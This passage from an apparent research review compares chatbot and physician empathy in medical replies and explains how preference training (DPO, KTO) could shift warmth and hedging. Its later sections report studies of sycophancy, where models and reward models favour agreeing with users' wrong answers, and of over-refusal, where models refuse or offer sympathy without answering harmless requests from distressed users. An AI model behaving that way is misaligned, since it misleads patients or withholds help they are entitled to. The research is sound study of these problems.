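It is also unclear which studies they pooled. The results section includes a study of inflammatory bowel disease that found practically no difference, but the methods section lists the AskDocs study instead. Howcroft and colleagues give effects of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for the other three studies. The simple average of all four is about 0.6 with the bowel disease study counted as zero, or about 1.1 with the AskDocs study, at 1.91. The published figure of 1.02 fits the list in the methods section better. This is only a rough check, since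 the two teams may have calculated effects differently, but 1.02 can't be taken as confirmation of 0.87.

Both reviews mainly cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested newer models, comparing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies from accounts tagged as physicians. Assessors gave the physicians' replies more negative empathy ratings than either model's. GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy. Agreement that the replies recognised uncertainty was above 90% for Gemini but below 90% for GPT-5, so these results don't suggest that GPT-5 had traded empathy for caution.

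### The real author and the stated author

Raters in most of these studies did not know who had written a reply, but patients usually do. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how much that knowledge matters. They took 65 of the AskDocs questions, with the physician's and ChatGPT's reply to each, and independently varied who had actually written the reply and who the reader thought had written it.

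Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited 2,484 people in the United States through two online platforms and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, remembered the stated author and could summarise the question. The table gives the average empathy ratings.

| Stated author | ChatGPT's reply | Physician's reply |
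|---|---|---|
| Physician | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 2.33 |

A reply's actual author changed its score by about one point, and its stated author changed it by about a third of a point. The two effects were additive, so replies written by ChatGPT but attributed to a physician scored highest. Correctly labeling the replies reduced ChatGPT's lead, but it still scored higher than physicians, 3.30 to 2.58.

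The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The paper also gives overall averages of 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians, which are closer together than the four group averages imply. Of the remaining participants, 978 believed that a physician had written the reply and 476 believed that a chatbot had. If people with one label failed the checks more often, the groups may have differed in more than the label.

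The effect of the label also matters for studies that hid the author, because readers can often guess who wrote a reply. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medicines, and its three evaluators, who had different levels of experience, each recognised at least 69 of 70 chatbot replies as AI-written. If readers in other studies also recognised chatbot replies and rated them lower for it, those studies may have underestimated how empathetic the same words would seem from a physician.

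#### What the replies contained

Ruben and colleagues also had 11 trained research assistants code the replies for 13 elements on a three-point scale, from not present to very present. The coders did not know that any of the texts came from a chatbot. In the table, a positive effect size means ChatGPT's replies had more of the element.

| Element | ChatGPT | Physicians | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
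| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
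| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

Validation and active listening come closest to expressed empathy, and ChatGPT's replies had more of both. But the largest difference was that ChatGPT's replies seemed less hurried. Readers may find a chatbot's replies empathetic partly because someone seems to have taken time over them.

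The researchers then grouped the elements that tended to occur together and tested which groups predicted readers' empathy ratings. A group that included validation, reassurance, listening and praise predicted higher ratings for both ChatGPT's and physicians' replies. Collaborative language and a lack of hurry also predicted higher ratings for ChatGPT's replies, while structure and encouragement to follow up predicted higher ratings for physicians'. The coded elements explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies but only 22% for ChatGPT's. This may be because ChatGPT's replies resembled one another more, leaving fewer differences for the codes to explain.

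One published exchange shows that expressed empathy can accompany caution. A 28-year-old was waiting for tests for a narrowed aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. ChatGPT wrote that it was "understandable that you are feeling anxious", declined to say whether the condition was likely, repeatedly referred the person to the cardiologist, and suggested seeing a mental health professional. The physician also began with sympathy but hedged far less, saying that the statistic described people who never get treatment and that this patient's chances were good.

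### Where physicians did as well or better

Both dermatology studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review favoured the human replies. In Reynolds and colleagues' study (2024), dermatologists answered their own patients, and physician raters found the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathetic than GPT-3.5's. Lay raters also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

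The other study, by Li and colleagues (2024), comes closer to measuring expressed empathy, because coders counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chat transcripts. Dermatologists made more such statements in total than Med-PaLM 2, Google's model for medical questions, although the model made more statements of compassion. The model was not instructed to be empathetic, and human experts screened its replies and blocked unsafe ones. Its lower total would fit the idea that specialised medical training makes a model less expressive, but the study did not include a general-purpose model for comparison.

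In the inflammatory bowel disease study that Richter and colleagues describe, ChatGPT averaged 3.98 for empathy and gastroenterologists averaged 3.95. Raters found ChatGPT less empathetic when the material came from consultations with several turns. Most of the evidence favouring chatbots comes from single replies, and a model that responds well to a patient's first message may respond less well to later ones.

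Chatbots also differ from one another in how empathetic their replies are. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to questions that autistic people had asked online in Chinese. ChatGPT averaged 3.64 for empathy, physicians 3.13 and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 3.11. ChatGPT's lead over ERNIE Bot was as large as its lead over the physicians. This difference between the chatbots must come from how developers built or trained them, but the study does not identify the cause. Although ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, evaluators preferred the physician's reply in 47% of cases and ChatGPT's in 35%, and they rated the physicians' replies as more useful.

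#### Messages from patients with cancer

The most striking result in the physicians' favour comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. Seventeen oncologists across China supplied 4,257 records of written consultations, and the researchers had GPT-4 reply to the patients' messages. Three oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer then rated the physicians' and GPT-4's replies for empathy from 1 to 5.

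The researchers separated requests for an explanation, such as what a scan result means, from requests for help with a treatment decision. The averages below are calculated from the published counts of each rating.

| Raters | Purpose of the message | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | Explanation | 2.48 | 4.01 |
| Oncologists | Treatment decision | 3.13 | 3.43 |
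| Patients | Explanation | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Patients | Treatment decision | 3.94 | 2.56 |

Patients rated GPT-4 and the physicians almost equally for explanations but strongly favoured the physicians for treatment decisions. The oncologists still rated GPT-4 higher for treatment decisions, so an evaluation that relied on clinicians alone would have missed the patients' preference.

The patients' other ratings may help explain why. For treatment decisions, they rated 93% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. They also rated GPT-4's replies less complete, although the oncologists considered nearly all of them complete. Perhaps GPT-4 left too much undecided for someone who had to choose a treatment, and patients took that as a lack of care. Bai and colleagues did not measure hedging, so this is a guess.

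The design may also have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It saw the patients' messages in order but not the physicians' replies, so when a patient answered a doctor's question, GPT-4 had to respond without knowing the question. That could make its reply seem inattentive, whatever the wording. On the other hand, before raters saw the replies, the researchers deleted GPT-4's disclaimers and its advice to consult a professional, which are among the most typical features of cautious neutrality.

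Other patients have judged chatbots more favourably. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues studied how patients perceive empathy in replies to questions about cancer (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among the evidence that readers consistently find AI more empathetic than physicians. Outside cancer care, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions from a German website. According to Richter and colleagues, 64 patients gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.18 for empathy and the experts' answers 2.70. Using patients as raters does not in itself reverse the finding that chatbots seem more empathetic, so the kind of question probably matters.

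Language may also matter. In a lupus study included in Howcroft and colleagues' review, patients who read English versions rated GPT-4's replies above rheumatologists' by 1.32 points out of 10. Among patients who read Chinese versions, the difference was only 0.18, which could be chance. But another Chinese study, on thyroid conditions, found one of the larger advantages for GPT-4, so language cannot be the whole explanation.

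### Neutral and caring at the same time

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) applied two automated classifiers to replies to 50 questions from iCliniq, a website where people consult physicians in writing. One classifier sorted each reply into one of five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". The other identified each reply's dominant emotion from a list of 28, including "caring".

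Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies, 92% were neutral in sentiment and 82% had "caring" as their dominant emotion, so at least 74% received both labels. Of the physicians' replies, 84% were neutral and 33% were caring. A reply can be both because the labels measure different things. If it consists mostly of facts, with good and bad news in balance, it can count as neutral even though its few emotional phrases are supportive. Finding that training made a model's replies more neutral on such a measure would therefore not show that they expressed less empathy.

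The prompt asked Claude for a "formal, scientific tone" in the third person, so these were not its default replies. That makes the high share of "caring" replies more surprising, but the sample is so small that a single reply changes each percentage by two points.

The sentiment classifier also proved unreliable on a second set of questions, which came from official health information and mostly asked for facts. It marked 82% of Claude's replies to these questions as "very negative". According to Barone and colleagues, this happened because Claude often hedged when it had little context, and the classifier treated evasive or uncertain wording as negative emotion. Asked about the side effects of ibuprofen, for example, Claude wrote that some people "may notice discomfort or sensitivity" and suggested talking to a healthcare provider. That answer is poor because it omits stomach ulcers, but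 it expresses little emotion. The emotion classifier found "approval" dominant in 86% of Claude's replies to the same questions, so about two-thirds or more were labelled both "very negative" and approving. A study that relied on this sentiment score could mistake an increase in hedging for a change in emotional tone.

Burns and colleagues avoided that problem by coding the replies by hand. In May 2025, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 iCliniq questions, using default settings and no special instructions. Two coders assigned each sentence or phrase to one of six emotions or a neutral category, then ranked the categories by how much of the reply they took up.

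Neutral ranked first in all 100 of the physicians' replies and 99 of each chatbot's, because most of the text was information. Compassion ranked second in 57 of the physicians' replies, 80 of GPT-4o's and 51 of Gemini's. It ranked second or third in 74 of the physicians' replies, all 100 of GPT-4o's and 82 of Gemini's. Thirteen of the physicians' replies contained only neutral sentences, compared with one of Gemini's and none of GPT-4o's.

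The coders counted offers of practical help, such as finding a nearby clinic, as compassion, so the category covers some warmth as well as expressed empathy. After the researchers excluded the 13 questions to which physicians had replied without any emotion, the chatbots and physicians did not differ significantly in how often compassion came second. The researchers did notice a difference in wording. Physicians tended to write "I understand your concern", while the chatbots named a feeling, such as being lost or frustrated, and called it understandable. The chatbots usually put such statements at the beginning and the end, with information in between.

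Hope came second in 17 of the physicians' replies but in only five of GPT-4o's, a significant difference. Empathy ratings might not capture this difference, even though encouragement had a larger effect than empathy in the trials that Howick and colleagues reviewed.

The iCliniq physicians are also a stronger comparison group than the AskDocs volunteers. In Burns and colleagues' sample, the iCliniq physicians wrote 194 words on average, nearly four times as many as the volunteers, although GPT-4o wrote 477 and Gemini 889. Barone and colleagues asked patients whether the tone of the replies was supportive and reassuring. The iCliniq physicians averaged 4.65 out of 5, Claude 4.70 and GPT-5 4.75. The chatbots' advantage almost disappeared when they were compared with physicians who wrote fuller answers. The models had been told to be formal, though, so their usual replies might have scored higher.

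### What the scores say about preference training

Preference training looks unlikely to strongly suppress expressed empathy, at least in the models that researchers have tested. OpenAI has used it for ChatGPT since the first release, and other developers use similar methods. Yet coders found more validation in ChatGPT's replies than in physicians' replies, and some compassion in every GPT-4o reply that Burns and colleagues examined. Instructions do not explain this. Howcroft and colleagues report that the studies in their review did not tell chatbots to emphasise empathy, although Armbruster and colleagues did ask ChatGPT to write as if it were a physician.

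Burns and colleagues suggest that training chatbots to be personable and agreeable may partly explain their emotional language, but they did not test this. Comparing chatbots with physicians is a poor way to measure the effects of training. The AskDocs physicians were volunteers who answered strangers in their spare time, and coders found their replies far more hurried than ChatGPT's. The chatbot's lead in empathy may therefore reflect the physicians' lack of time, in which case it is not evidence that training made the model warmer or colder.

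Length is hard to separate from empathy for the same reason. Howcroft and colleagues' review includes a study of questions about breast reconstruction. Medical students found ChatGPT's full replies significantly more empathetic than those of surgeons and their colleagues, but did not find a significant difference for its brief replies. The study was small, so it may have missed a real advantage for the brief replies. Still, extra length gives a writer room for acknowledgement and makes any reply seem less hurried. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to compare replies of equal length with and without the acknowledgement.

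Researchers have also removed some of the caution from chatbots' replies before asking for ratings. Ayers and colleagues deleted statements that identified the writer as an AI, and Armbruster and colleagues deleted phrases such as "I am not a physician". These edits were necessary to hide the author, but Burns and colleagues found a disclaimer of this kind in 58% of Gemini's replies and 10% of GPT-4o's, so patients who use the chatbots directly may find them colder than the raters did.

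None of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review compared a chatbot with the same model before preference training, and neither did Ruben, Bai, Barone, Burns or their colleagues. If a model's average empathy score fell from 4.5 before this training to 3.65 afterwards, readers would notice a substantial loss, but the model would still far outscore the AskDocs physicians, at 2.15.

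## How could preference training make a medical reply warmer or more neutral?

Judges who reward cautious wording can unintentionally make a model's replies colder. The mathematics of preference training shows when this would happen and how small an opposing preference would prevent it.

### From judgements to probabilities

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, called its reward, and that judges usually, though not always, pick the reply with the higher score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it as the starting point for DPO. If x is the patient's message, y₁ and y₂ are two replies and r(x, y) is the reward of reply y to message x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ is:

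P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here exp(r) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. If one reply's reward is 1 higher than the other's, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, it wins 88% of the time.

Preference training uses only the difference between the two replies' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a message changes nothing. If judges compare two equally cold replies to a frightened patient, their choice doesn't show how much they value empathy, even if they would have preferred a kinder reply.

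Training then raises the average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model after SFT. A positive number, β, sets how heavy that penalty is. The best solution is:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives reply y to message x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β makes the rewards change the probabilities more. A reply that the reference model never gives still has a probability of zero after training, whatever its reward.

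DPO aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the message and cancels out when judges compare two replies to it. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. For a pair in which judges preferred y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the loss is:

Loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

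Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely than the rejected one, with both likelihoods measured relative to the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order influence each update the most.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one task, they used it to control the sentiment of generated text, so DPO can change tone, but they did not measure empathy.

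### How rewarding hedges can remove empathy

Suppose the reference model's reply to the man with the fluttering heart can be warm or plain, and hedged or unhedged, which makes four possible replies. A warm reply includes the sentence about his father's death, and a plain reply omits it. Judges give hedged replies an extra reward of 1, warmth doesn't affect the reward, and β is 0.5.

Each hedged reply's probability is then multiplied by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.39. The four values become 0.739, 0.40, 2.217 and 0.20, which add up to 3.556. Dividing each by that total gives the second column of percentages in the table. The last column adds a reward of 0.5 for warmth.

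| Reply | Reference model | Reward for hedging | Rewards for hedging and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, hedged | 10% | 21% | 36% |
| Warm, unhedged | 40% | 11% | 20% |
| Plain, hedged | 30% | 62% | 40% |
| Plain, unhedged | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| All warm replies | 50% | 32% | 56% |

The share of warm replies falls from 50% to 32% after training, although nobody penalised warmth, because hedged replies grow from 40% of the total to 83%. Both before and after training, a quarter of hedged replies are warm, compared with two-thirds of unhedged ones.

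If warmth and hedging were independent in the reference model, the same reward would not reduce warmth. With half of all replies warm and 40% hedged, warm hedged replies and neutral hedged replies would each have a probability of 0.20, and warm unhedged replies and neutral unhedged replies would each have a probability of 0.30. The reward would still raise hedged replies to 83%, but warm replies would stay at 50%.

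A mild preference for warmth can also offset the loss, even when the preference for caution is much stronger. A warmth reward of about 0.38 would keep warm replies at 50%, and a reward of 0.5 would raise them above that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges with the 0.38 preference would choose the warm reply in only 59% of otherwise equal pairs, whereas they choose the hedged reply in 73%.

A lower β makes the side effect worse. With β at 0.25 and no reward for warmth, the share of warm replies falls to 26%, close to the 25% found among hedged replies. With β at 1, it falls only to 40%.

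Real training could reduce warmth more than this calculation suggests, because it must infer the rewards from examples. In a pair with one hedged and one unhedged reply, the hedged one is warm 25% of the time and the unhedged one 67%. If judges prefer the hedged reply, the preferred replies would tend to be plain, and a reward model could wrongly learn that judges like plainness itself. Comparing replies that differ only in the acknowledgement would help prevent this.

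### Do judges reward hedging?

Early studies mostly found that judges dislike hedges, contrary to what the example assumes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of certainty 0.82. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that expressions of doubt received negative scores. Human raters tended to reject replies that expressed doubt, but they showed no general preference for certainty.

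Model judges were also biased against expressed uncertainty. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 judge favoured the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons when neither expressed uncertainty, but in 22.8% when the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to the stronger model's answers.

Newer reward models still penalise expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a widely used benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to mathematics and knowledge questions. All five favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

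If judges of medical replies had the same preference, the worked example would have the opposite result. A penalty of 1 for hedging would raise the share of warm replies from 50% to 63%, because the unhedged replies were warmer. The model's replies would become both more empathetic and more confident, which could be dangerous if the confidence was misplaced.

However, Fein and colleagues tested only a narrow kind of hedging, a blanket disclaimer on questions with one correct answer. A doctor who writes that brief flutters are "usually harmless" is saying that harmful causes are uncommon, and judges may value that information. The increase in "seems to be" after DPO on image questions showed that preferences for hedging also vary with the task.

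Judges appear to favour both hedging and empathy in personal advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for such advice from three public collections of preference data. GPT-4o labelled the preferred and rejected replies for emotional validation and for indirect language, which includes hedges and suggestions in place of commands. The preferred replies contained significantly more of both. The comparison can't show whether judges liked both features or liked only one, which happened to come with the other.

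The finished chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested also combined validation with indirect language. When answering open-ended questions about subjects such as relationships and loneliness, they validated the user's feelings in an average of 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human replies, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. Someone who writes about a frightening symptom is asking for both facts and comfort, so neither the factual tests nor the advice data show which preferences would dominate.

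### Empathy, agreement and a chatty tone

Cheng and colleagues count emotional validation as a form of sycophancy, because a reply can comfort people without challenging a mistaken belief or harmful plan. Their scoring method, ELEPHANT, flags validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing, among other behaviours. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the validation score for flagging any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer.

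That flaw makes the score useful as a rough measure of expressed empathy, but it would also make the score a risky training target. *FIGS* tested replies written to minimise ELEPHANT's scores for validation, indirect language and framing. The replies passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate test for an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who rewarded low ELEPHANT scores could therefore directly train a model to be cold, even if hedging and plainness were uncorrelated.

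Judges also often reward agreement with a user's claims, which is different from acknowledging the user's feelings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. Newer tests by Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

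Suppose the man with the flutter had added, "I'm sure it's only stress." A reward for agreement would favour a reply that agrees with him, while a reward for expressed empathy would favour one that acknowledges his fear and still sends him for a heart tracing. If the kinder reply in a comparison is also the more agreeable one, we can't tell from that comparison which quality is being rewarded.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by removing the internal signal linked to each bias. This worked fairly well for the bias against hedging. The corrected models still favoured direct answers when they had ranked the options correctly, but favoured hedged answers when they had not. The correction worked less well for the bias towards agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Developers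 may therefore find the bias against hedging easier to adjust.

A penalty on length could also discourage empathy, since an acknowledgement adds words. Older reward models tended to score long answers higher, but several newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested penalised them, even when the longer answer was correct and the shorter one was wrong. The long answers averaged 477 words and the short correct ones 171. A sentence about the man's father adds 19 words, so any penalty would probably be much smaller.

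Preferences also differ between groups of raters. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while annotators for the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disliked them. PRISM also supplied two-thirds of the requests in Cheng and colleagues' analysis, where preferred replies contained more validation. Some raters may therefore dislike a chatty tone but welcome an acknowledgement of their feelings, which is a reason to reward the two separately.

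A related quality is how much a text sounds like a particular person. *HumT DumT* (2025) measures this human-like tone by comparing the probabilities of different pronouns for the implied speaker. The sentence about the man's father would probably sound more personal than a hospital leaflet. If raters preferred impersonal text, training on their preferences could remove such sentences even if the raters didn't object to empathy.

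Movva et al. found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Training on such votes alone would be unlikely to produce a cautious model, so much of the caution in finished chatbots probably comes from other training data or from written guidelines.

### Preference training may have little left to change

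Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears. The table shows their average ELEPHANT scores, which combine two measures of emotional validation, one of indirect language, and one of acceptance of the user's framing. Higher scores mean GPT-4o flagged more replies.

| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
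|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Emotional validation and indirect language rose sharply during SFT in every model. Preference training (DPO in OLMo and Tülu, a related method in SmolLM3) then changed the average by at most four percentage points, so it neither created nor removed the validating style.

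This fits the formula, in which preference training reweights replies that the reference model already gives. If SFT has made validation common, further training can increase it only slightly but could reduce it a lot. However, the preference data for these models did not favor colder replies. In all three families, preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

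The preference training of other models may still have shaped the result. Yang and colleagues point out that more advanced models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training. A small model that imitates their replies can pick up a validating style before its own preference training begins. The three models are also general-purpose, and none of their developers aimed to make medical replies more cautious, so the study can't rule out that training for caution would reduce expressed empathy.

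A model that stops acknowledging distress may still be able to detect it. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote short scenes that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside an urn, and used simple classifiers to identify the emotion from a model's internal activity. The classifiers scored 0.988 for the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B and 0.981 for the version trained to follow instructions, where 1 is perfect. They also told emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly in both versions. Keeman did not study replies, but the result suggests that a model whose replies became colder would still detect the emotion and would have changed how it writes about it.

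A model can detect an emotion without reflecting it in its reply. *From Encoding to Generation* asked a small Llama model to answer as a medical assistant in one or two sentences. On the paper's measure of similarity to the user's emotion, the users' messages averaged 0.239 and the model's replies 0.125. The drop was largest for anger, while replies to grateful users matched the emotion more closely than the messages did. But a calm reply to an angry patient can be empathetic, so a weaker match does not show a loss of empathy. The study tested only the finished model, so its results can't show whether preference training caused the drop.

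### When caution removes the answer and leaves the sympathy

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, may produce sympathetic replies that don't help, rather than colder ones. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, studied this in two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave each model 128 harmless requests, once after a calm opening ("My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced.") and once after a distressed one.

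Distress raised the refusal rate from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama, an increase of three requests, and from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen. Qwen's increase may be inflated, because the program that counted refusals included any reply that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if an answer followed. It counted 27 refusals among Qwen's replies to distressed users, but a separate classification of the full replies found only 18 that gave no answer. At least nine of the counted refusals were therefore answers, some of which may have opened with sympathy.

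In another test, the researchers made the distress part of the request, which is closer to how patients write. They kept 124 of the rewritten requests. The table shows how the two models replied.

| Model | Where the distress appeared | Direct answer | Answer with empathy | Sympathy without an answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before the request | 68 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Llama | Within the request | 56 | 27 | 34 | 7 |
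| Qwen | Before the request | 49 | 61 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen | Within the request | 8 | 78 | 36 | 2 |

When the distress was part of the request, more than a quarter of each model's replies acknowledged the distress without answering the request. A comparable reply to the man with the flutter would be: "I'm so sorry about your father. That sounds frightening. Please reach out to someone you trust." This would probably earn a high grade for empathy under Shetty's version of the ECCS, although it omits the heart tracing and the warning signs. A developer who tracked only empathy scores would miss those omissions.

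The study does not show that safety training caused these replies, because it did not compare the models with versions without it. Qwen also rewrote the requests and may have made some less clear. The requests came from safety test sets, and many only looked dangerous, such as one for a story about a character who uses heroin. Ordinary medical questions may trigger fewer empty replies.

Under the formula, training could produce sympathetic replies that don't answer the user's request if judges reward both avoiding requests that look risky and showing sympathy towards distressed users. Such replies would earn both rewards, so to discourage them, judges would need to penalise the missing answer heavily enough to outweigh the two combined.

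Miao and colleagues tried to restore the answers without retraining the models, using a method called EmoRSS. It adjusts a model's internal activity just before it replies, to counter the shift towards refusal that distress causes. When the distress came before the request, EmoRSS raised the number of replies that answered it from 98 to 112 for Llama and from 110 to 119 for Qwen. Answers with empathy fell from 30 to 24 for Llama and from 61 to 49 for Qwen, mostly because some became direct answers. When the distress was part of the request itself, most of the replies that had offered sympathy without an answer still did so.

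A simpler approach reduced empathy much more. The researchers had each model restate the distressed request in neutral words and then answer the restated version. Llama answered 104 of the 128 requests and Qwen 119, but only one of those 223 answers acknowledged the user's distress. The restatement had removed the distress before the models answered, so the replies lost empathy without any change in the models' training.

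## What happens to empathy when a model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so they can show what a particular kind of training did. In the studies described here, empathy scores mostly rose when developers trained for empathy, but they fell when researchers trained models on old chatbot answers without changing the tone. Other models did most of the scoring, and few of the tests used ordinary messages from patients.

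### Preference training that rewards empathy

*Empathy by Design* used DPO to adapt three open models to questions from people who look after someone with dementia. The researchers collected 1,000 questions based on published material about caregiving. For each question, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safety restrictions wrote one reply to prefer and one to reject. It followed these instructions, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

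| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Simple but accurate | Complex but accurate |
| Supplements and medication | Do not prescribe | Prescribe |
| Tone | Friendly and sympathetic | Rude and cold |
| Length | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |

Every pair therefore rewarded warmth together with one kind of caution, avoiding prescriptions. For the man with the fluttering heart, the preferred reply might be "That sounds frightening, and your doctor can check it with a heart tracing," and the rejected one "Commence a beta blocker." No pair compared a cold reply that prescribed nothing with a kind one that recommended a drug, so the training could not show what happens when warmth and caution conflict. The researchers also didn't measure hedging.

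In testing, the models answered 500 other questions. A model judge scored each reply's empathy and factual correctness from 0 to 1, and a formula estimated the US school grade needed to understand it. The table shows the scores before and after DPO.

| Model | Empathy | Correctness | School grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 to 0.725 | 0.730 to 0.782 | 12.7 to 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.522 to 0.720 | 0.522 to 0.720 | 10.4 to 9.3 |
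| Mistral 7B | 0.707 to 0.756 | 0.706 to 0.755 | 11.9 to 9.3 |

Empathy rose in all three models, but the figures look odd. DeepSeek's empathy score equals its correctness score both before and after training, and Mistral's two scores differ by only 0.001. Either the judge barely distinguished the two qualities or some numbers were put in the wrong table. Only Llama's two scores are clearly different. Its empathy rose by just 0.029 in the table, but the paper's text reports a rise from 0.71 to 0.83.

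The training format also called for the model to begin with one compassionate sentence acknowledging the user's concern. The example of a preferred reply opens with the statement that caring for someone with behavioural symptoms can be overwhelming. This is expressed empathy, but a model could learn to open every reply this way, even when the person hasn't mentioned a difficulty.

#### Three ways of training on the same replies

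*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* compared SFT, DPO and a third method on the same material. GPT-4o mini rewrote about 50,000 patient-doctor exchanges from a medical website. In the new versions, the patient expressed fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor gave the same information in a soothing way. The researchers also rewrote the test questions so that each would contain an empathic opportunity.

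SFT trained the model to imitate the soothing replies, and DPO trained it to favor them over the doctors' original replies. The third method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also trains on preferences but doesn't need pairs. Each example is a single reply labeled good or bad, for instance by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

KTO uses the same log ratio as DPO, r = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], but compares it with z, the average of r over the model's own replies. With σ and β as before, the value of an example is:

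- σ(β(r − z)) if the reply is good
- σ(β(z − r)) if the reply is bad

Training raises these values, making good replies more likely than the average shift would predict and bad replies less likely. Developers can also weight good and bad examples differently.

The researchers used Llama 3.2, a very small model with 1 billion parameters. EmoLLaMA, a model built to recognise emotion, scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring each reply was. The table shows the average of those three scores. It also shows BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of words in a reply that also occur in the doctor's original.

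| Version | Emotion score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Original model with a prompt asking for emotional replies | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 |
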